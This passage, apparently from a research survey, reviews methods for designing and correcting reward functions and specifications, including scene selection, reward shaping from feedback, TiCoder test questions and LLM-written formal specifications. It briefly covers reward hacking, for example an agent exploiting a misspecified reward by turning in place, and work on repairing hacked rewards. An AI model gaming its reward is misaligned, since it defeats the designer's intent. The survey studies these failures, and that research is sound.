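In some of the scenes that the experts rated most strongly as edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules. In three of the examples He and Dragan show, the car only just avoids a collision. A designer who sees this has to decide how close is too close, and how much speed or comfort the car should give up to keep a bigger distance. A crash doesn't raise these questions, because nearly any sensible reward penalises crashing.

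He and Dragan say that people in industry commonly look for edge cases by counting violations. Such a search would rank a near miss no higher than a perfect drive, since both score zero. In the table above, it would pick the unavoidable cone over the narrow gap, even though only the gap can separate the two rewards. He and Dragan make this case with examples but didn't test violation counting as a fourth method.

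A list of violations is itself a specification, so it can have the same flaws as any other. This one is too permissive because it allows tailgating, and too strict because it counts hard braking as a violation even when there has been an accident ahead. The scenes would be much less necessary if the designer could write a complete list of rules for good driving.

### What the software needs to know in advance

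He and Dragan's method needs a simulator, or a learned model of the world, that can produce the scenes that matter. In their simple simulator, the other cars drive at constant speed and never react, and some scenes are unrealistic because another car runs into a cone. The software also has to work out the best drive for every candidate reward in every scene. That is feasible when a planner can produce more than 150 drives a second, but not when each candidate needs an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a problem He and Dragan leave open.

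The reliance on a known set of features is probably more serious. If the designer cares about cyclists but none of the six features represents them, all 500 candidates will ignore cyclists in the same way, and a scene with a cyclist will have an information gain of zero, however badly the car behaves. In Alice's case, the method could find the lava only if the simulator contained lava and the reward had a feature for it. The software will never pick a scene in order to reveal a missing feature. If the designer notices one, they can add it, and the software will reinterpret all their earlier rewards with the new feature included.

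### Writing a separate reward for each scene

Designers often find that a change which improves behaviour in one scene makes it worse in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Software then treated each reward as evidence about one common reward, using the same kind of model as for Alice. The study compared this method with the usual one, in which people write a single reward for all environments. Thirty people used both methods for a grid world, and 60 used both for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase.

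On average, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and reduced the robot's shortfall from ideal behaviour in new environments by 69.8%. People also found it easier. The quality advantage remained when the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward, so it didn't come from the inference alone.

In further grid-world experiments with five types of terrain, the approach had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four types, and little or none when each contained two or all five. It saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

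Ratner and colleagues also measured each environment's difficulty by how many different rewards would produce the right path in it. People spent longer on environments where few rewards worked, but the final reward was then better, because a reward that worked there gave more information about the true reward. Informative examples can therefore be harder for the designer, and information gain doesn't measure that difficulty.

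These participants could all see the path the robot was supposed to take, so they were trying to match it. A designer normally has to decide what the right path is, as He and Dragan's experts did. Ratner and colleagues left open the question of which environments to show when there are many to choose from, and He and Dragan's method is one answer.

### Booth's search for typical examples

Serena Booth, who led the Hungry Thirsty study, had earlier helped develop a different way of finding informative behaviour. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied it to image classifiers. The user chooses a confidence level, and the software searches for realistic images that produce it. One image it found showed only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier's confidence that it contained a sphere was 97.1%. When the researchers removed a small red cylinder, that confidence fell to 0.1%.

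Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, extended the method to robots. The user names a behaviour, such as swerving, and the software samples scenes according to

P(scene | behaviour) ∝ P(scene) × (how strongly the robot shows the behaviour there).

The first factor keeps the examples typical. Without it, a search for the worst swerving might find a car that meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. Somebody whose cars will only drive in New York would learn more from a less violent swerve around a pedestrian. He and Dragan's rule has no such factor, so it may select a rare scene over a common one if the rare one separates the candidates better, but a designer using it doesn't have to know which behaviour to look for.

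In one case, RoCUS led to a revision. A robot arm often failed to reach targets under a table divider. Zhou and colleagues sampled the targets it reached most successfully and found that all of them were on the left. They made the arm keep a greater distance from the divider, after which it performed much better and could also reach targets on the right. They didn't test whether other people could use such examples to make similar revisions. Booth's summary of her doctoral research, *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* (2023), still lists how to combine the search for examples with the revision of specifications as an open question.

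### Recent work

Newer methods choose scenes in more developed ways, but most ask people for something easier than a reward. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, show a person two paths and ask which is better. The software samples varied candidate rewards, plans the best path for each, and picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It also redesigns the scene, for instance by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's map, and uses the gains from earlier attempts to decide which scene to try next. This is the kind of improvement that He and Dragan had suggested, since their own software only chose among 64 random scenes. Tung and colleagues report that the method learned rewards more accurately and from fewer comparisons than earlier ones, and that users found it less mentally demanding. However, a person who only compares paths can't add a missing feature.

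*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to demonstrations, choosing the environment in which an expert's behaviour would be most informative.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the reward that a person has written and learn a correction to add to it. Their software trains an agent on the current reward and collects preferences between the agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. The correction is trained to avoid changing the written reward on pairs it already ranks correctly. On the other pairs, training favours lowering the reward for the worse trajectory over raising it for the better one, on the assumption that written rewards usually err by scoring bad behaviour too highly. On tasks known for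 faulty rewards, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, though the preferences were simulated. The correction is a neural network, so the designer can't simply read what has changed.

Nobody seems to have tested He and Dragan's way of choosing scenes with a language model writing the rewards. Such systems mostly focus on choosing among rewards or trained agents. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote rewards for a racing game, a vision model picked the best of the resulting drivers, and one of the researchers commented on that driver before the next round. To save training time, the system first discarded rewards that disagreed with earlier preferences, using the same alignment score that Muslimani and colleagues gave to designers. The drivers raced on only one track with one model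 of car, so the researchers could have missed a reward that worked only there. *RDA* (2026), which has a vision model judge the agent's behaviour, likewise defines the problem as finding a good reward for a given environment.

If a model judges the chosen scenes, the relevant behaviour also has to be visible. In the tests for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves, and they had to render them again.

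## Side-by-side demonstrations of what a correction changed

Anyone who corrects an agent, like a designer who revises a reward, has to decide whether to keep the result. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people make that decision. Participants corrected a simulated agent, and most then saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Those who compared the two only in the situation they had just corrected often kept the worse one.

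### The task

The agent moved around a small grid where it could collect coloured balls on its way to a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these values, took a short quiz and played three practice games. Everyone therefore had the same intended behaviour, and the researchers could calculate which version of the agent was better.

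In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent play on one board, reviewed its moves, and entered a different move wherever they disagreed. The software then proposed a new agent from six that the researchers had trained in advance on different rewards, some with a heavy penalty for lava and others with a light one. It considered only agents similar to the current one and picked the one whose moves matched the most corrections so far. Corrections could therefore affect which agent was picked, but they never changed a reward. An agent that matched the corrections on one board could still do worse on others.

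Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, leaving out those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections. They assigned participants at random to four groups:

- **Control (69 people):** a notice that the agent had changed, with no demonstration and no choice. The new agent took over automatically.
- **Same context (62 people):** both agents on the board where the participant had made the corrections.
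- **Random context (76 people):** both agents on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **Salient contrast (73 people):** both agents on the board where their scores differed most.

To find a salient contrast, the software calculates for each board

gap = |new agent's score - old agent's score|

and shows the board with the largest gap. If two agents differ only in how they treat red balls, a board with the red ball in a far corner may show no difference at all, while a board with the ball in the agent's path will.

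Showing only the board with the largest gap can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 8 on the eighteenth. It is better by half a point on average, but the participant will see only the loss.

### Which demonstrations helped

Participants who saw salient contrasts were the most accurate at picking the agent with the better average score over the 18 boards. Those who saw the same board again were the most accurate about that board, though their lead over the control group was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of demonstration was clearest when an update had made the agent worse.

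| | Same context | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices after helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Correct choices after harmful updates, judged on all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| "The explanations helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" (average rating) | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Final agent's skill compared with the participant's own (1 to 7, 4 = equal) | 3.13 | 3.64 |

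The same-context group kept 58% of the harmful updates, compared with 27% for the salient-contrast group. The significance tests seem to treat each choice as independent, although each person made up to five, so the p-values are probably too small. The gap between the groups is large enough that this may not matter much.

The salient-contrast group's agents also scored higher, averaging 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-context group and 8.11 for the control group. The paper reports no significant difference in agent scores between the salient-contrast and same-context groups.

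To measure trust, the researchers let participants choose whether they or their final agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. People in the salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, though only the difference from the random-context group was significant. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement, but in this group, unlike the others, the people who chose the agent had better agents than those who didn't.

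Participants' overall satisfaction with the demonstrations didn't differ significantly between groups, so asking users which kind they liked would not have revealed which kind helped them choose.

### The belief that feedback always helps

Solomon and colleagues attribute people's decisions to keep harmful updates to a default belief that feedback improves the agent, much as people who check a formal rule for a robot tend to judge it valid. Someone who believes this has little reason to look for cases where the new agent does worse, so they keep the bad revision and their next corrections start from a worse agent. Participants kept harmful updates even though they had read, before comparing the agents, that updates could make performance worse.

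But the study inferred the belief from people's choices, and the same-context group had another reason to choose badly. The software had selected each new agent because it matched corrections on the same board they saw. In the control group, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board, while 65% raised the average over all boards. Somebody who watches an agent improve on one board may reasonably conclude that it has improved in general, without believing that feedback always helps, and testing a new rule on the example that prompted it has the same problem.

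People can also underrate a system they are correcting. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked 107 people to review a face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80% over three rounds. Participants thought it became less accurate. Those who corrected its mistakes by redrawing boxes around faces had a more negative view of how it had changed than those who only marked each result right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

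The result was reversed with a text classifier, also at a constant 80%. In two experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, people thought the classifier was improving, including those who gave no feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people notice errors more when the right answer is obvious, and gradually accept the system's reasoning when the answer is partly a matter of opinion. This explanation is tentative because the two tasks also differed in other ways. Whatever the cause, people can think a system is getting better or worse when it hasn't changed.

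### Finding contrasts without a known score

In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, the software could find the largest gap because it had the scoring rule. A system with an exact rule for what its user wanted could simply report both average scores, but a designer who is still revising a reward has no such rule to give it.

An earlier method avoids this requirement. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, run two agents together until they choose different actions, then let each continue separately for a few steps. Each agent has its own estimate of how much reward it can expect from any situation. The software puts the two agents' estimates on a common scale and adds them to get a value V for each situation. The importance of a disagreement is then

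|V(where one agent ends up) - V(where the other ends up)|.

A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or right scores low if both cars soon reach the same place, but high if one agent ends up somewhere that both agents rate well and the other ends up somewhere that both rate badly.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people, who had to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. Some saw the most important disagreements between the two agents, and others saw separate highlights of each agent. Those who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs of agents. The separate highlights made the best agent look indecisive to some people, probably because of a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents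 had more of a given trait, and the advantage of seeing disagreements was less consistent.

The agents' estimates come from their rewards, so faults in the rewards can carry over to the estimates. If neither reward penalises tailgating, a disagreement about tailgating may rank low. If both agents tailgate, the software will find no disagreement to show. The person therefore needs to see what the revision left wrong as well as what it changed.

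### Turning a comment into a change of reward

In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) describe ITERS, a method that uses a person's objections to change the reward itself. It works in rounds:

1. The software trains an agent for a while on the current reward, then shows the user the ten runs that score best under that reward.
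2. The user marks a stretch of unwanted behaviour and says why it is unwanted. The reason can be a feature of the situation (such as the car's speed), the actions taken, or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. The software generates 10,000 similar stretches of behaviour. It keeps whatever the user named and randomises the rest.
4. A neural network learns from these to predict how many times the user has marked behaviour like this.
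5. The software subtracts a penalty from the reward, and training resumes.

In effect, the agent now receives

new reward = original reward - λ × predicted number of marks,

where λ sets the strength of the correction and the prediction depends on the last few steps. If the user keeps marking the same behaviour in later rounds, the penalty grows.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with something missing from the reward.

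| Task | What the reward left out | What the user marked | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | a cost for turning | four turns in a row | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | a cost for changing lanes | more than two lane changes in five steps | 123 |
| Managing a shop's stock | the cost of deliveries | more than five orders in a week | 4.3 |

On the grid, the agent lost a point for moving forward but not for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With ITERS, it learned to do about as well as an agent trained on the correct reward, both there and on the stock task. On the highway, its lane changes fell to about the number made by an agent trained on the correct reward. The highway needed many more marks because a car can weave between lanes in many different ways.

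All the feedback was simulated by a program that marked exactly the behaviour the reward had failed to penalise and always gave the right reason. The results also depended on λ. On the highway, a value of 2 worked but 0.5 and 1 were too weak, while on the grid 0.1 worked better than 0.2. The researchers could check these settings against the correct reward, which a real user doesn't have.

Unlike He and Dragan's method, ITERS can correct for something the reward has no term for, if the user can describe it. But a poor reason can do a lot of damage, because the software copies it into thousands of examples. Suppose a user dislikes a car weaving through empty lanes and names its position across the road as the reason. The software will randomise the surrounding traffic, so the penalty may also discourage lane changes that avoid a crash.

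Later work offers some evidence that reasons help. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a reward learned from preferences alone often picks up on features that happened to accompany the preferred behaviour. Adding stated reasons made their learned rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate in changed conditions. It also seems to help when the robot tells the person what is unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) report that people gave more informative demonstrations when a robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as distance to a laptop, than when they just watched it move.

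In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), real people typed corrections to a robot arm's path. The software updated the reward after each correction and had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. However, as in Ratner and colleagues' experiments, participants could see the intended path and only had to match it.

### Corrections based on a mistaken belief

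Mistaken expectations can spoil a correction as well as the original reward, because a person may object to good behaviour. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, give the example of someone who wrongly thinks that a safe shortcut is dangerous. If this person objects whenever the agent takes it, the software may infer that they prefer longer routes.

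Suppose a shortcut takes 8 steps, three of them along a cliff edge, and a detour takes 14. Each step loses 1 point and a fall loses 100, as in the study. On firm ground, the shortcut is better by 6 points. But someone who believes each edge tile has a one-in-three chance of causing a fall will estimate the chance of a safe crossing at (2/3)³, or about 30%, and insist on the detour. If the software is built on the assumption that this person knows the ground is firm, it may infer from the 6 points they gave up that they dislike edge tiles by at least 2 points each. The revised reward will then keep the agent away from safe edges on other maps too. A side-by-side demonstration may not expose the mistake, because the person will approve when they see the new agent take the detour.

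Shaheen and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan routes past cliffs for a character called Elfie. Participants saw a grassy or an icy landscape, then read either that the ground was stable or that it was dangerously slippery. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, and gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, or placing obstacles that forced a new plan. They never saw Elfie walk a route, so nothing they observed could change their beliefs.

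People who read that the ground was stable rated the edge as much safer, and their feedback favoured routes closer to it. The total shift in feedback was about one standard deviation in both landscapes. The researchers could attribute 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice to the measured change in belief. Some of the rest may come from people giving the feedback they thought the text was meant to produce, or from a single five-point question being a crude measure of belief. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem. They didn't train an agent on the feedback, so the study doesn't show how much worse the resulting reward would be.

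Watching the agent take the shortcut might correct the belief, but slowly. Even on slippery ground, the agent would cross three edge tiles without incident about 30% of the time, so one safe crossing proves little. Shaheen and colleagues also point out that a cautious person may never let the agent try.

### Inferring what the person believes

Shaheen and colleagues propose no remedy of their own but refer readers to earlier methods. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes one that estimates the person's reward and their beliefs about the robot together. The method assumes that people rate a robot's behaviour by how closely it matches what they would expect, given what they want and what they think the robot's actions do. It then searches for a combination of reward and beliefs that would explain the ratings.

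In one simulation, the rater wrongly believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. Gong and Zhang's method recovered the pattern of the rater's reward, while methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite.

In a small study, people rated a robot fetching coffee in the rain. An umbrella would keep the robot dry but might make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels, with 12 valid participants in each. People expected the humanoid to spill more, though it was less likely to, and said they cared more about it getting wet. The method learned this preference correctly from the ratings, while a version that did not account for mistaken beliefs learned the reverse.

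Many combinations of reward and belief can explain the same ratings. Someone who always rejects the cliff edge may fear a fall or just dislike edges. Showing them an edge with a fence along it could reveal which, but only if the software has such a scene. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) instead presents a method that learns a person's beliefs from tasks where their goal is known, then uses those beliefs to interpret their behaviour where it isn't. In simulations, the method recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations when a standard method couldn't.

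Gong and Zhang note that once the software has identified a mistaken belief, the simplest response is to tell the person. In Shaheen and colleagues' experiment, a few lines of text were enough to change both beliefs and feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also found that priming people about an agent's abilities changed both their beliefs and which behaviour they preferred, but it did not test whether this produces better agents when human feedback drives the whole training process.

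## Test cases that developers approve or reject before seeing generated code

Programmers can use tests to learn what a specification for generated code allows, which is faster than training an agent and watching it act. A test pairs an input with the output the program should give. TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, has a language model write both tests and code, then asks the programmer whether particular tests are right before it shows any code. After each answer, it removes the candidate programs that disagree with that answer. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) described the first version, and *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial of a later version with programmers.

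### How TiCoder chooses a test

Both papers use the example of a function that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The request doesn't say whether "aa_bb_cc" counts. It comes from a benchmark with a hidden correct solution, which accepts exactly two sequences and therefore rejects that string. TiCoder can bring the ambiguity to light as follows:

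1. The programmer describes the function and gives its name and inputs.
2. The model writes a batch of candidate programs and, separately, a batch of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the programmer the test with the highest score (explained below) and asks whether it matches what they want. They can answer yes, no or "undefined", which is for inputs the function was never meant to handle, such as the square root of -4.
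5. After a yes, TiCoder removes the programs that fail the test. After a no, it removes those that pass. After "undefined", it removes nothing.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 a few times, then shows the approved tests and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

The score measures how evenly a test splits the remaining programs:

score = min(number that pass, number that fail) / max(number that pass, number that fail)

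Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate it with three programs and three tests.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lets the first sequence start with a capital | passes | passes | passes |
| B: allows more than two sequences | fails | passes | passes |
| C: correct | fails | fails | passes |
| **Score** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Tests 1 and 2 expect the wrong output, and test 3 expects the right one. Test 3 scores zero because every program passes it, so approving it would eliminate none of them. Tests 1 and 2 tie, although rejecting test 2 would leave only the correct program, while rejecting test 1 would leave both B and C. Before the programmer answers, TiCoder would rank the faulty program A first because it passes all three of the model's tests, including the two wrong ones.

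If the programs are equally likely and none crash, the test with the most even split also has the highest information gain, the measure He and Dragan used to choose driving scenes. But TiCoder leaves crashing programs out of the score, which can waste a question. For a function whose input was a list of numbers, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. The correct solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and the question removed no programs.

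*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which one rejected test resolves an ambiguity. A user asks for a function to "find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder first proposes that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. The user approves, but this output is correct whether or not the function keeps duplicates. TiCoder then proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user rejects this test, and TiCoder removes the programs that keep duplicates.

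The rejection rules out [2, 2] but doesn't specify the correct output. Most people would want [2], but someone could want to drop every number that appears more than once. Lahiri points out that "remove duplicates" can mean either. Another version of TiCoder therefore lets users who reject a test supply the correct output.

### The user study

Fakhoury and colleagues compared the two versions with ordinary code suggestions. They recruited 15 people. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, although nine came from academia. The tasks were the underscore function, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and finding the largest product of a rising run of numbers. Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one based on the benchmark's solution. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say which program was correct, if any, and could run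 the code.

Each participant used a different assistant for each task, and the researchers varied the pairings and the order. One assistant showed all five programs. Another asked participants to judge two tests with proposed outputs, and the third showed the same tests and asked participants to supply the outputs. If participants answered correctly, three or four of the five programs remained.

| | No tests | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
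|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100, self-reported) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

With 15 attempts per assistant, these proportions are roughly 6, 13 and 10 correct evaluations. The improvement was significant for people who judged a proposed output (p = 0.001) but not for those who had to supply it. Cognitive load was significantly lower with either kind of test (p = 0.007 and p = 0.012). Time didn't differ significantly, so there was no sign that answering the questions slowed people down. Confidence didn't differ significantly either, even though people without tests were wrong more than half the time.

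Having fewer programs to choose from can't fully explain the result, because going from five programs to three would raise the success rate of random guessing only from 20% to 33%. The tests also seem to have helped people understand the task. One participant without tests asked whether the product task meant multiplying just two neighbouring numbers, and made the question clear only by inventing an example. Participants with tests could point to a test instead. No participants saw the tests while still choosing among all five programs, so the study can't separate the two effects.

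The researchers had also picked tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, so nobody had to answer a useless question.

### One wrong answer removes every correct program

In the missing-number task, participants had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. One test was `find_First_Missing([1,2,4,6])`, for which the correct output is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output, half gave 0 and half gave 3, the first number missing between the list's elements.

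When participants answered 3, TiCoder kept only the programs that returned 3, which eliminated every correct program because a correct program returns 0. Any wrong yes or no has the same effect, since a correct program is always inconsistent with a wrong verdict. The participant can then succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs is right. Software by He and Dragan allows for designers' mistakes by lowering a candidate's probability without ruling it out. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a test they are unsure about.

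Judging a proposed output may have been easier here only because the proposal was right. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the error if the assistant had proposed 3. The underscore task, where both proposed outputs were wrong, provides some evidence against this. In one test, the proposed output for "Hello_world" was true. Everyone who saw that test rejected it, while one of the five people who had to supply the output got it wrong. This evidence is limited, though, because a capital letter is easier to spot than a missing zero.

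The study counted 3 as a mistake because the task description set the intended behaviour. A programmer who typed the same description for their own project might want 3, and then the words "starting from 0" would be the mistake. TiCoder would keep the right programs but leave the faulty description unchanged. Participants couldn't have corrected it either, because the researchers kept the prompts fixed and didn't let anyone edit the code. The study therefore shows that verdicts on tests help people select a program, but it did not test whether those verdicts help people rewrite a specification.

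### Benchmark gains with a simulated user

Both papers also tested TiCoder on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems, using a simulated user that answered each question by running the hidden correct solution. In 2022, with OpenAI's Codex model, one question raised the share of problems solved by 22.49 percentage points on MBPP and 24.79 on HumanEval. Five questions raised it by 37.71 and 53.98 points.

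The 2024 paper tested seven models, including the Codex model code-davinci-002 and GPT-4-32k. These are old models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. With yes, no and "undefined" as the only answers, TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct for the following percentages of problems:

| Model and benchmark | No questions | One question | Five questions | At least one correct program among 100 |
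|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 48.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 89.8 |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 89.0 |

The last column matters because verdicts can only choose among programs that the model has already written.

Fakhoury and colleagues call these results an upper bound for real users because the simulated user never makes a mistake. If a person answers each question correctly 90% of the time and never skips one, the correct programs remain after five questions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The abstract's average gain of 45.97 points within five questions also looks too high, because the individual results for the version in which users supply outputs average about 33.5 points.

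Another experiment compared TiCoder with putting tests into the prompt. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k solved 78.3% of problems when its prompt included one of the benchmark's tests and 80.9% when it included all of them, compared with 81.6% after a single TiCoder question. On HumanEval, the figures were 65.3%, 70.4% and 76.1%. The model sometimes wrote programs that failed tests in its prompt, whereas TiCoder ran the programs and discarded those that failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since TiCoder chose from 100 programs, while the prompt-only figures are for a single attempt.

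Choosing questions carefully also helped in later simulations. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved 87.2% of a set of coding problems after four open questions chosen by information gain, compared with 75.1% after four baseline questions.

### Beyond short functions

Lahiri argues that checkable specifications matter more now that coding agents write entire features that people may never read. Better models don't remove the need for them. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that a model can be good at writing code without being good at clarifying an ambiguous request. But TiCoder finds ambiguities by comparing many complete programs, which takes a lot of computation when each program is long. Developers also often change existing software, so the specification has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change.

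A generated specification also needs checking, and only the user can say what they meant. Lahiri proposes measuring whether a specification accepts correct behaviour and whether it rejects incorrect behaviour. Software can do this by taking an input with its correct output, altering the output, and checking that the specification accepts the original pair and rejects the altered one.

This kind of check caught a fault in a formal specification that GPT-4 had written for the shared-elements task. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The method still needs correct outputs to start from, and someone who knows the intention has to supply them.

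Developers may not read the tests. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared Claude Code with Aporia, a coding assistant that records a programmer's design decisions and turns them into test suites. Eleven participants said they did not always engage with the tests from either assistant, and many saw the tests more as a way for the agent to check itself. Five traced Aporia's tests back to their recorded decisions to confirm that it had understood them. TiCoder avoids long test suites by asking about one test at a time. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing such targeted questions with having developers approve every test.

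Multiple-choice questions might reduce mistakes like the one with 0 and 3. In *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a user called Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She supplies one edited photo, but it also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and another that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. The researchers' tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of Alice and two other people and asks which faces should stay clear. Each answer corresponds to a group of programs, and the tool tries to make the groups equal in size. The share of programs that any answer is guaranteed to remove is

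1 - (size of largest group / number of programs).

If four possible answers divide the programs into equal groups, any answer removes three quarters of them, while a yes-or-no question can guarantee removing at most half. Across four fairly narrow domains, including table transformations and image search, Socrates always found the intended program, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of tasks. People also answered its questions 38% more accurately. Someone who saw both 0 and 3 as options would at least know there was a choice to make.

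### A proof that took four task descriptions

On longer tasks, an agent's failure to finish may be the example that exposes a gap in the instructions. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, report on about 500 hours of supervised work with the coding agent Claude Code to formalise statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on some data performs on new data. People planned the proofs and wrote the task descriptions, and the agent wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

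Unstructured instructions failed about 70% of the time. The first-attempt failure rate fell to about 15% when the description included an exact statement to prove, pointers to existing results, a detailed plan and explicit limits. These are rough estimates by Zhang and colleagues from their own project, and they add that the newest models may not need the pointers.

One theorem, which extended a known inequality to a wider class of functions, took four versions of the task description.

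| Version | What the description contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof plan that left one step to "Fatou-type arguments" | The agent failed at that step |
| 2 | The same step as a separate task, with the names of results to use | The agent left the proof incomplete |
| 3 | Another part of the proof as a separate task | The agent proved that part, so only the difficult step remained |
| 4 | The whole theorem, with detailed instructions for the difficult step | The agent succeeded on the first attempt |

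Fatou's lemma is a rule about limits of integrals, and the version in Lean's library applies only to functions that are never negative. The proof needed it for t log t, which is negative when t is between 0 and 1. Since t log t never falls below -1/e (about -0.37), one can add 1/e to the function, apply the lemma, and then subtract 1/e. The first two descriptions mentioned that the function had a lower bound but didn't include the step of adding a constant, and the second included an instruction to use a lemma whose condition the function didn't meet. Version 4 included that step and an instruction to work with numbers that are allowed to be infinite.

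Zhang and colleagues found that retrying with the same description almost never worked, and that each failure pointed to something they had left out. The failures helped them complete their instructions, but the theorem they wanted was the same in versions 1 and 4.

In three other cases, the agent was asked to prove a false statement. One statement used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which isn't valid for a curve that can both rise and fall. The agent kept leaving the proofs incomplete and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites, but it missed the errors in several rounds of its own review. People eventually found them by constructing counterexamples. An incomplete proof can therefore mean that the plan is too vague or that the statement is false, and these problems need very different fixes. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement whenever an agent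 repeatedly fails to prove it.

### Specifications that models revise without a person

A model can also revise a specification by itself, using the results of an automatic check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,403 short C programs, 500 correct and 903 faulty. Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) read a plain-language requirement and a program that might not meet it, then wrote a formal specification. A verifier tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification. If the program is faulty and the specification is faithful to the requirement, the proof should fail.

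Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one. The specification "The result is the largest number" is faithful, and the program fails it. "The result is in the list" is too weak to catch the fault. "The result is the last number" describes what the faulty program does, so the verifier would accept the program under this specification too. Wang and colleagues call such a specification "misled".

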